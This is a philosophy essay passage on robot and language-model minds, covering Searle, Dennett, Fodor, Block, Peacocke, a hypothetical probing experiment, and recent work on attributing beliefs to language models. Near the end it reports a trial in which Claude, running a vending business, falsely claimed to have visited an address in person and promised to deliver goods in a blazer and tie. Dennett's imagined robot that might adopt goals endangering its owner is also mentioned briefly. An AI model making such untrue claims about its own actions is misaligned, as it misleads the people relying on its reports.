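Searle holds that the man understands English but not Chinese, even if he has the same kind of program for Chinese as he might have for English. He understands English because he is a certain kind of organism, whose biological structure can cause perception, understanding and other intentional states. Searle compares this to photosynthesis and lactation. Nobody expects a computer simulation of these processes to produce sugar or milk, or a simulated rainstorm to make anyone wet.

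Searle makes the same reply to people who propose a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaces the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system produces correct answers in Chinese, but Searle thinks that the man and the pipes don't understand them, either separately or together. He argues that the pipes reproduce the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

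Searle allows that things other than brains like ours could have minds. He says that an artificial machine with neurons enough like ours could obviously think, and that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff. Whether other chemistry could produce a mind is, for him, a question for science, like whether other chemistry could produce photosynthesis. If engineers one day build devices with the right causal powers, he has no objection to saying that the devices think. In 1992 he called it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could duplicate all the powers of neurons, but he admitted that nobody could rule it out without investigation.

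Searle says only that the powers that matter are the ones that produce intentionality, so an engineer who wanted to know whether her robot had them would not know what to test. His comparison with a simulated storm, which isn't wet, is also open to question, because a machine that simulates a person doing sums does the sums. Searle grants that his adding machine has "calculating capacities". Functionalists think that believing is more like adding than like raining, and to show that they are wrong, Searle has to rely on the Chinese room argument again.

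Ziemke's work with Thellman separates predicting robots from the question of whether their minds are real, and on that second question he is close to Searle. Thellman and Ziemke list a 2016 work of his alongside Searle's paper among those that treat intentionality as a biological property, and they put Dennett and McCarthy among those who don't. Ziemke can consistently hold both views, because ascribing intentionality to a robot can help people predict it even if only living things have intentionality of their own. People ascribe intentionality to Donald Duck in the same way, an example that Thellman and Ziemke take from 2015 work by Ziemke and colleagues. Someone who holds both views will also be unpersuaded by the robot reply, since cameras and wheels give a program a body but don't make it a living one.

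### The link to consciousness

Searle later added a condition that would exclude many more machines. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he argues that a state can be intentional only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. He calls this the connection principle.

Searle's argument starts from the fact that people think about things under some descriptions and not others. A man who knows no chemistry may want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O. Searle calls this the "aspectual shape" of the man's desire. Behaviour can't settle which shape it has, because whenever the man looks for water he is also looking for H₂O. Asking him doesn't settle it either, since we would first have to know what he means by "water" and "H₂O". Searle thinks that a description of the man's neurons would also leave it out, because even if a law of nature let us infer the desire from the neurons,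 we would still have to make the inference.

Now suppose the man is in a dreamless sleep. He still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado, although the only thing going on in him is the activity of neurons, which has no aspectual shape on its own. Searle concludes that his brain state counts as this belief only because it can cause the corresponding conscious thought. Brain damage or repression might prevent him from ever having the thought, but the state must be of a kind that could produce it. The insulation around his nerve fibres, by contrast, could never be one of his thoughts, even though he couldn't think without it.

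For robots, this implies much more than the Chinese room argument does. If a robot's states could never produce conscious thoughts, none of them would be beliefs, even if the robot passed every test that Fodor's engineer could devise. Thoughts and feelings, which people seem to treat differently in robots, would then be closely connected.

The weak point is the claim that only possible consciousness could give the sleeping man's belief its shape. Fodor could explain the shape by saying that the man has one symbol for water and would need a different one for H₂O, and that the symbols remain distinct while he sleeps. Searle would ask what gives the symbols their meaning. Fodor has to answer that, but the question belongs to the old dispute about programs and adds no new reason to bring in consciousness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who rejects the link between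 understanding and consciousness can hold that a program produces the first without the second.

### How we know that other people have minds

If good predictions don't show that a robot has a mind, perhaps they can't show that other people have minds either. Searle also heard this objection at Yale, where people argued that behaviour is our only evidence that other people understand Chinese, so if a computer behaves just as well, we should say that it understands too.

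Searle briefly replies that the issue is what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they do. Since he has argued that a program and its output can exist without understanding, he concludes that understanding must be something more. This reply is fair but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why we are entitled to attribute understanding in this sense to other people.

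Searle wrote in 1980 that we find it natural to attribute mental states to apes and dogs because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because we can see that they are made of similar stuff to ourselves. In 1992 he turned this into the principle that the same causes have the same effects and similar causes have similar effects. He is certain that his dog is conscious because it has eyes, ears and skin much like his own, and reacts as one would expect when someone pinches its skin or shouts in its ear. A radio produces intelligent speech, but nobody thinks it is conscious, because we know roughly how radios work.

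Searle imagines how science might extend this to doubtful cases. Suppose neurophysiologists found that removing some feature *x* of the human brain always made people unconscious, and restoring it always woke them. If snakes had *x* and mites lacked it, we could reasonably conclude that snakes were conscious and mites weren't. He expects the truth to be much more complicated. He also says that outside philosophy, people simply deal with other people differently from cars, without treating other minds as a hypothesis.

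This sensibly explains why we trust our judgement about people and dogs. But it doesn't justify denying that robots have minds, because Searle says that similar causes are a sufficient reason to attribute a mind, not a necessary one. The causes of a robot's behaviour may also be similar to ours in some respects and different in others. A functionalist will say that what matters is how the brain is organised, and that a robot could be organised the same way. So Searle needs the Chinese room argument to show that sharing a program is the wrong kind of similarity.

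Searle agrees that if a robot behaved just like a person over a wide range of situations, and we knew nothing more about it, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute intentionality to it. We would assume that something like our own mental states caused its behaviour. Once we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did, we would drop that assumption and regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

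A bystander who knows nothing about how robots work could reasonably but wrongly believe that a very human-like robot has a mind. If an engineer then told her about the program, she would, on Searle's view, no longer have a reason to believe this, but her predictions of the robot's behavior would be just as good as before.

### Dennett's coin detector

Dennett rejects intrinsic intentionality and argues that the meanings of people's mental states are as derived as those of any machine's states. He starts with the device in an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. When someone puts in a quarter, the device goes into a state, Q, that means roughly "a US quarter is here now". If a worthless metal disc of the right size and weight produces Q, the device has made a mistake.

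Suppose someone ships the device to Panama. For some years Panama's quarter-balboas were made from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines couldn't distinguish them. A local drinks company installs the device because it will accept quarter-balboas. Now Q means "a quarter-balboa is here now", and the device makes a mistake when it accepts a US quarter. The device's location and what people use it for have changed, but nothing inside it has.

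Searle can accept all of this as a clear case of derived intentionality. According to Dennett, Fodor said in conversation that Searle was right about artefacts like this one. Dennett then imagines a far more capable machine. Someone who wants to see the year 2401 has himself frozen inside a robot that must protect him until then. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, make plans, and bargain with other robots that have the same job. It may even adopt goals of its own that put its owner at risk. Dennett says that if everything the robot thinks has only derived meaning because somebody built it to serve his purposes, then the same is true of us. On the biologist Richard Dawkins's account, natural selection has built people, like other organisms, as machines that preserve their genes.

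An obvious objection is that genes don't mean anything. A French sentence gets its meaning from speakers who have thoughts to express, and genes have no thoughts. Dennett replies that natural selection can favour a feature for a reason that nobody has in mind. For example, it favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make. He thinks this is enough to give an organ a purpose, and that the states of our brains get their meanings from purposes of this kind.

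If he is right, we can't dismiss a robot's beliefs just because it has a designer. But Searle's main reason for denying that the robot has beliefs is that it only follows rules about symbols. He allows that an artificial machine could think if it had the right causal powers. The coin detector doesn't show that following rules about symbols is enough to have beliefs.

Dennett and Searle also disagree about whether there is always a fact about what someone's thoughts mean. Dennett imagines sending a man called Jones, without his knowledge, to a planet where the animals that look exactly like horses belong to another species. When Jones sees one, he might mistakenly believe that it is a horse, or his thought might now correctly pick out the local animal. Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which is right beyond which interpretation is most useful, just as there may be none about what Q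 means if the coin detector has arrived in Panama by accident and nobody has yet decided to use it. Searle thinks that what Jones believes is a fact about Jones, whether or not anyone else could discover it, and that there is no such fact about the coin detector because it has no beliefs.

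## Machines that behave alike but work differently

Dennett, Fodor and Searle disagree about whether two robots could always behave alike while only one of them had beliefs. Philosophers have imagined machines to test this, and a similar question now arises about language models, whose internal workings engineers can inspect.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour on any subject. He thinks the machine has no intelligence, meaning that it can't think or reason at all.

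People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation in which one side's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then uses the list as follows:

1. A judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
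3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

The conversation continues this way until the hour is up. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

He contrasts the machine with a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because someone at the other end hears the questions. Nobody hears what the judge asks the machine. Its programmers finished their work before the conversation began, so the capacity to reply belongs to the machine.

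Block extends the idea to a robot. He argues that an intelligent being could have eyes that work like a film camera, with each picture made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures would be finite, and so would the number of possible sequences of pictures in a given time. Programmers could in principle list what a person would do after each sequence. A robot with this list would act like a person in every situation.

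A bystander could predict what Block's robot would do at the locked front door in the same way she would predict the more capable delivery robot. She would be right the next day too, because the responses on the list depend on everything that has happened to the robot so far.

Someone might object that we ordinarily judge intelligence by what people say and do, so Block is giving the word a new meaning. He replies with the example of a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. We would think he was a genius until we learned his method. The example shows that a good performance can mislead us, but the man is more like the radio than the machine, because two intelligent players are choosing the moves. Block makes a better point in a footnote. He says the machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had come into existence by accident,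 so his objection is to how little the machine does with the list.

Block admits he can't say much about what richer processing would involve, though he suspects it has to do with general principles of learning and problem solving. He doesn't require it to resemble human thinking. If we met Martians who behaved like us but reasoned by different methods, he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent.

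### Peacocke's marionette

In 1983 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body without a brain, controlled by a computer on Mars. According to Byrne's *Interpretivism*, the computer has a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do, given what has happened so far and what is happening now. The body therefore behaves just as a human would. Peacocke says it is "just a Martian marionette" and has no beliefs or desires.

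Peacocke's marionette is very like Block's robot, except that the list is on another planet. The computer controlling the marionette only consults this list, so the name is misleading. It suggests a puppeteer who decides on each movement, like an operator steering the delivery robot from a control room.

Byrne thinks Peacocke's verdict is debatable. He thinks our opinion of the body's mental life shouldn't change if someone shrank the computer to the size of a brain and put it in the body's head. He is probably right that distance doesn't matter, but someone who thinks a list on Mars has no beliefs can say the same about a list in the head.

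A live puppeteer would cause a problem for Dennett. Byrne reads him as holding that people have exactly the beliefs an ideal interpreter would attribute to them. If the interpreter first had to check whether a thinking Martian was in control, she would need to know whether the Martians really thought. They might be puppets of Venusians, who might be puppets of Plutonians. Byrne answers that the case works just as well without thinking puppeteers, so the interpreter avoids this regress.

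### Four copies of a courier

Four imaginary machines would do whatever a human courier called Ana would do in any situation. The first is a robot with a lookup table. The second is a marionette controlled by a list on Mars. The third is a robot that makes plans by combining internal symbols for doors, parcels and customers. The fourth is a copy of Ana that a laboratory built cell by cell.

A bystander who asks what Ana would believe and want will predict all four equally well. In the earlier formula, M (the attributed mind) and B (the behavioural dispositions) are the same for all four, so only R (the facts about the machine's own mind) could differ. The asterisks mark verdicts inferred from a philosopher's general view.

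| Machine | Dennett | Fodor | Searle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Beliefs, by his predictive test*; no intelligence, by a condition that Block says he accepts* | No beliefs* | No beliefs* |
| Marionette controlled by a list | Same as the lookup table* | No beliefs* | No beliefs* |
| Robot with explicit representations | Beliefs* | Beliefs, if the representations meet his conditions* | No beliefs |
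| Cell-by-cell copy | Beliefs* | Beliefs* | Beliefs |

Dennett's statement that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way applies to all four machines. All four also pass his test for a real pattern, which requires only that the behaviour have a description shorter than a full list of it. The list inside the lookup table is unimaginably long, but the same behaviour can be described more briefly in terms of what Ana believes and wants.

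For Fodor, the lookup table lacks states that work together as beliefs do. It has one entry for finding the door locked on a wet Monday and another for finding it locked on a dry Tuesday. Changing one entry wouldn't change the other, so neither is a general belief about the door that guides the robot. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* lists Fodor's other requirements for thinking, including the ability to recombine parts of thoughts into new ones. The lookup table can't do this, because somebody had to write out every combination in advance. The robot with symbols might be able to. The copy has whatever inner states Ana has, so Fodor would credit it with beliefs if he credits her with them.

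Another of Block's cases shows that having symbols isn't enough. He imagines a robot with a complete theory of someone's psychology and a description of that person's current state. If that person were Ana, the robot would work out from the locked door that she would believe it was locked and go round to the side, and the robot would then go there too. It would have many explicit representations, but they would be about Ana's beliefs. Block thinks such a robot arguably has no thoughts of its own, though he concedes that he hasn't fully argued for this and that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. Fodor would need to know that the robot had a symbol meaning "the door is locked", not just one meaning "Ana believes that the door is locked".

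For Searle, the first three machines only run programs, while the copy has neurons like ours. Block, whose conclusion is narrower, thinks some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent but rejects the lookup table because its processing is so simple.

The robot with explicit representations matters most for robotics because it is the only one of the four that resembles anything engineers build. It is also the only one Fodor and Searle disagree about.

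### Dennett's reply about what could be built

Nobody could build the complete lookup table. Block makes a rough estimate by assuming that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of possible conversations is then:

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

This is more than the number of particles in the universe. According to Block, Dennett stressed this point at a 1978 conference and proposed a new condition, that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything without an exponential explosion of search, in which every added step multiplies the work. The lookup table doesn't meet this condition.

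Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He adds that Dennett, by setting a condition on what goes on inside the machine, concedes that behaviour isn't enough. He also finds the condition ambiguous. If a system only has to delay the combinatorial explosion for long enough, a smaller lookup table with some clever tricks might pass a realistic test. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might fail, because human thinking may also only delay it.

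Block is right that this is a concession. Dennett can't both accept the condition and say that two machines with the same dispositions must be equally intelligent. But the concession makes little practical difference to his view, because a machine that relied only on a list could succeed only over a narrow range.

Suppose a delivery robot's sensor checks for an obstacle ten times as it approaches a doorway, and each check either detects one or doesn't. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences, and an engineer could easily list a response to each in a lookup table. Over 20 doorways, there are 2²⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁶⁰. If the robot's behaviour depended on the whole day in ways that no simple rule captured, nobody could store the table. Good predictions therefore rule out a lookup table when they cover a long and varied period, but not when they cover a single doorway. So Dennett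 has a reason to insist on variety, and Fodor has better evidence that there is something more organised inside the robot.

Dennett (1994) gives a more practical reply in *Get Real*. He was working with engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on Cog, a humanoid robot they hoped would learn hand-eye coordination and much else during a long "infancy". He says the engineers wouldn't be impressed to hear that Cog lacked intrinsic intentionality unless someone could show that this would make it blunder about or fail to learn. He adds that if Cog could find a thorn, recognise that it was bad and quickly pull it out, it would be hard to persuade the engineers that anything was missing.

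He is similarly doubtful about differences in a robot's design that would never show in its behaviour. He asks what practical importance they would have and how anyone could detect them from outside.

This is sensible advice for someone building a robot, but whether a robot has beliefs could be a real question even if the answer made no difference to its builders. Engineers can also open a robot, not just watch it from outside.

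### Looking for a belief inside a network

An engineer can easily find the mark for a locked door in a robot's labelled map. Many current systems have no such labels. A large language model is a network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Engineers also train networks to control robots by turning camera images and instructions in words into movements. The internal states of both kinds of network are long lists of numbers, and no programmer chose what each number would stand for.

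One way to interpret these numbers is to train a probe, a small program that predicts some fact from them alone, such as whether the robot has found the front door locked. If the probe does well on cases it wasn't trained on, the numbers carry information about the door. An engineer can then change the numbers and see whether the robot acts differently.

To count as belief-like, a state should meet at least three criteria:

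- Accuracy: it usually matches the facts that the system has been able to detect.
- Coherence: it fits the system's other states, so that the system doesn't also represent the locked door as open.
- Use: the system's behaviour depends on it.

A probe by itself doesn't test whether a system uses the information the probe reads. An example Dennett uses in a dispute about seeing illustrates this. If he makes a face at an empty camera obscura, a dark room with a pinhole in one wall, a full-colour image of his smirk appears on the opposite wall. The room doesn't see the smirk, and nothing happens as a result of the image, but a probe could still read the smirk from the wall.

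Here is a hypothetical experiment on the more capable delivery robot, with invented numbers. In 200 new trials, half with a locked front door and half with an open one, the probe correctly identifies whether the robot has found the door locked or open 190 times, compared with about 100 for guessing. The engineers then take 100 trials in which the robot has found the door locked and would normally go to the side entrance, and change its internal state so that the probe reads "open". The robot goes back to the front door in 88 of them, but in only 4 after random changes of the same size. In 80 of the 88 trials, it also stops telling the customer that it will be late.

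The 190 correct reports are evidence of accuracy. The difference between 88 and 4 is evidence of use, because it shows that an arbitrary disturbance to the network doesn't have the same effect. The messages to customers are some evidence of coherence, since the same change affects both the messages and where the robot goes.

Fodor would take this as good evidence that the robot has a separate inner state that is about the door and guides its behaviour. He would still want to know whether the robot could combine that state with others in new ways, such as working out that a second parcel for the same building should also go to the side. He would also need an account of why the state means that the door is locked.

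Dennett would say that the robot's behaviour had already shown that it had beliefs. The experiment would help explain how the robot produces that behaviour. If the engineers found no separate state for the locked door, he would still say the robot believed the door was locked.

Searle could accept all the experiment's results and still deny that it had anything to do with belief. He would say the state has only derived meaning, which it gets from the engineers who interpret it. Better probes wouldn't change his mind, because he doesn't dispute that programs have states that cause behaviour.

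The experiment would, however, distinguish the robot from a lookup table that behaved in exactly the same way, because the two machines would respond differently to internal changes. To make the lookup table treat the door as open, an engineer would have to rewrite a separate entry for every possible history.

### Arguments from failure and from origin

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two common ways of arguing that language models have no minds. They use "deflationists" for people who reject all attributions of mental states to these models, and "inflationists" for people who accept at least some.

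They describe a robustness strategy, which relies on a model's failures. They compare it to the reasoning of a tutor whose student does well on her arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor may suspect that he has memorised the answers. Likewise, if a model solves a puzzle about false beliefs but fails when someone slightly changes the story, it may never have understood the puzzle. The deflationist suspects that the model works a little like Block's machine.

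Grzankowski and colleagues accept that failures can count as evidence but recommend caution. For example, language models have struggled to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". They receive the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. The delivery robot's collision with the glass door is similar, because the robot may plan well with the data from its sensor.

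People also make odd mistakes, and we don't conclude that they can't think. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", though it was Noah who took them. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a crash and a surgeon says that the injured boy is "my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models still gave that answer to a version of the riddle which said that the mother had died.

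These examples show that a single failure proves little. They help the inflationist less if a model fails across many versions of a task and nothing about its inputs explains why. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that a bad enough pattern of errors could be strong evidence against an ability. They add that it is hard to say how different a test must be from a model's training data, which companies usually keep private, or which features of human belief a machine must share.

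The other strategy, which Grzankowski and colleagues call etiological, relies on how a model came to be or how it works. One version claims that because a model only predicts the next token, we don't need beliefs to explain what it does. This argument works only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt both conditions. We can explain what a person does by her neurons without denying that she has beliefs. Predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be an exercise in logic. And "it multiplies matrices" would be true whatever the model wrote, so it doesn't help anyone predict the output.

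The strategy works better against a model's reports of conscious experience. The model's training text includes many descriptions of human experience, so we would expect it to produce similar descriptions whether or not it had any experiences.

Another version is that the way a model was trained rules out understanding. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text can't be based on any picture of the reader's state of mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent people's states of mind anyway, especially when developers train it on which answers people prefer. This is a fair reply to the claim that a model can't learn this, but showing that one does would require looking inside it, as in the probing experiment.

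They treat Searle's Chinese room as the classic argument that mental states are unnecessary for explaining what a computer does. But showing that a mental explanation is compatible with a mechanical one doesn't answer Searle, who denies that running a program is enough for understanding.

### Minimal cognitive agents

Grzankowski and colleagues defend a "modest inflationism". They hold that it can be legitimate to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to language models, but that attributing consciousness requires much more caution. They use Fodor's account to define an F-belief as an internal state that has content and plays the causal role of a belief. Human belief may involve more, such as self-awareness or emotion, but they think that if a language model has F-beliefs, it has a genuine, though simple, kind of mental state.

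One objection is that this definition makes the claim trivial, since anything that meets the definition of an F-belief obviously has one. The paper replies that the definition isn't arbitrary, because it picks out a real kind of mental state, but a deflationist can deny that something so simple is mental. The paper presents the claim that models sometimes have F-beliefs as a working hypothesis and doesn't report an experiment showing that any model does.

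In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin notes that people can predict an assistant such as ChatGPT quite well by treating it as a helpful agent with suitable beliefs and goals. He asks what explains this success if the assistant is only playing a role. When an actor plays an angry man, the actor's own intentions explain why the character shouts.

Shevlin grants that we may not need an actor to explain the earliest language models, which often drifted from one voice to another. He compares them to a parlour game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only part of what the others wrote. But current assistants keep a fairly stable character, take in new information, search the web and work with other programs. He thinks this is hard to explain without attributing some real beliefs, desires and intentions to them. He calls such systems minimal cognitive agents, because they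 may have few other mental states.

Shevlin argues that the concept of belief applies to machines better than most mental concepts do, because we attribute beliefs largely on the basis of stable patterns of behaviour. If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against farming animals, we say she believes that eating meat is wrong, without knowing anything about her brain. Shevlin calls concepts like this shallow. Nausea is a deeper concept, tied to particular processes in the body, so we shouldn't expect a language model to feel sick.

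He also suggests that a state can be more or less like a typical belief in several ways, including how it responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states, and how much emotion it involves. Human beliefs already vary. For example, people with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't fit this into a wider account of the world. Some philosophers think the delusion is partly belief and partly imagination. A language model's states might likewise resemble beliefs in some respects and not in others.

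One objection is that the same reasoning applies to chess computers. Shevlin replies that a chess computer's states concern only the game, while a language model's cover almost every subject people write about and can combine to form new ideas. Another objection is that a model often loses what it learned from a user when the conversation ends. Shevlin treats this as another way its states differ from typical human beliefs.

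We have to judge a model's beliefs and desires mainly by what it does, because its statements about itself are a poor guide to them. Shevlin describes a 2025 trial in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine business in its offices. Claude wrote that it had visited an address in person and that it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anyone who took these statements as evidence of its intentions would have predicted its behavior badly.

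Shevlin sets aside consciousness and the question of what gives a state its content, which for Searle is the main question. He recognises that his case is therefore incomplete for anyone who thinks a mental state needs more than a useful interpretation.

Shevlin's argument about the actor is close to Fodor's argument from success. Block's machine, a complete lookup table, is a problem for both because it would keep a stable character and take in new information with no actor behind the role. Shevlin can reply that nobody could store such a table, so a real assistant must be doing something more organised. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the assistant is organised the way beliefs and desires are.

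### How much applies to robots

The robustness strategy is easy to apply to robots. If a robot goes round to the side entrance of one building but keeps pushing at an identical locked door in another, that is some evidence that it has learned only a route. But we would first have to check that its sensors could detect the second door.

The reply to the objection that a language model "only predicts the next token" also answers the objection that a robot "only sends signals to its motors". But arguments that a language model can't have a mind because it has no body don't apply to robots. Searle's Chinese room argument still applies, since he extended it to a program inside a robot.

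The worry about training text matters less for a silent delivery robot, because it makes no claims about its own mind. A similar worry could arise if engineers trained the robot on recordings of human couriers. The robot might then turn its head at a door because the couriers did, without using the movement to look at anything.

Shevlin's answer about chess computers suggests that most simple robots aren't minimal cognitive agents. A machine that only rolls and brakes has states as limited as a chess program's, so it probably wouldn't qualify.

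A robot that used a language model to talk might do better, but its words might not match its movements. It might tell the customer that the front door is locked and then roll straight towards it. A bystander predicting where it would go should rely on how it had moved before. An engineer could change the internal state behind the words and see whether the robot also changed direction. If it didn't, Fodor would have no reason to think that the belief it seemed to express was guiding its movements.
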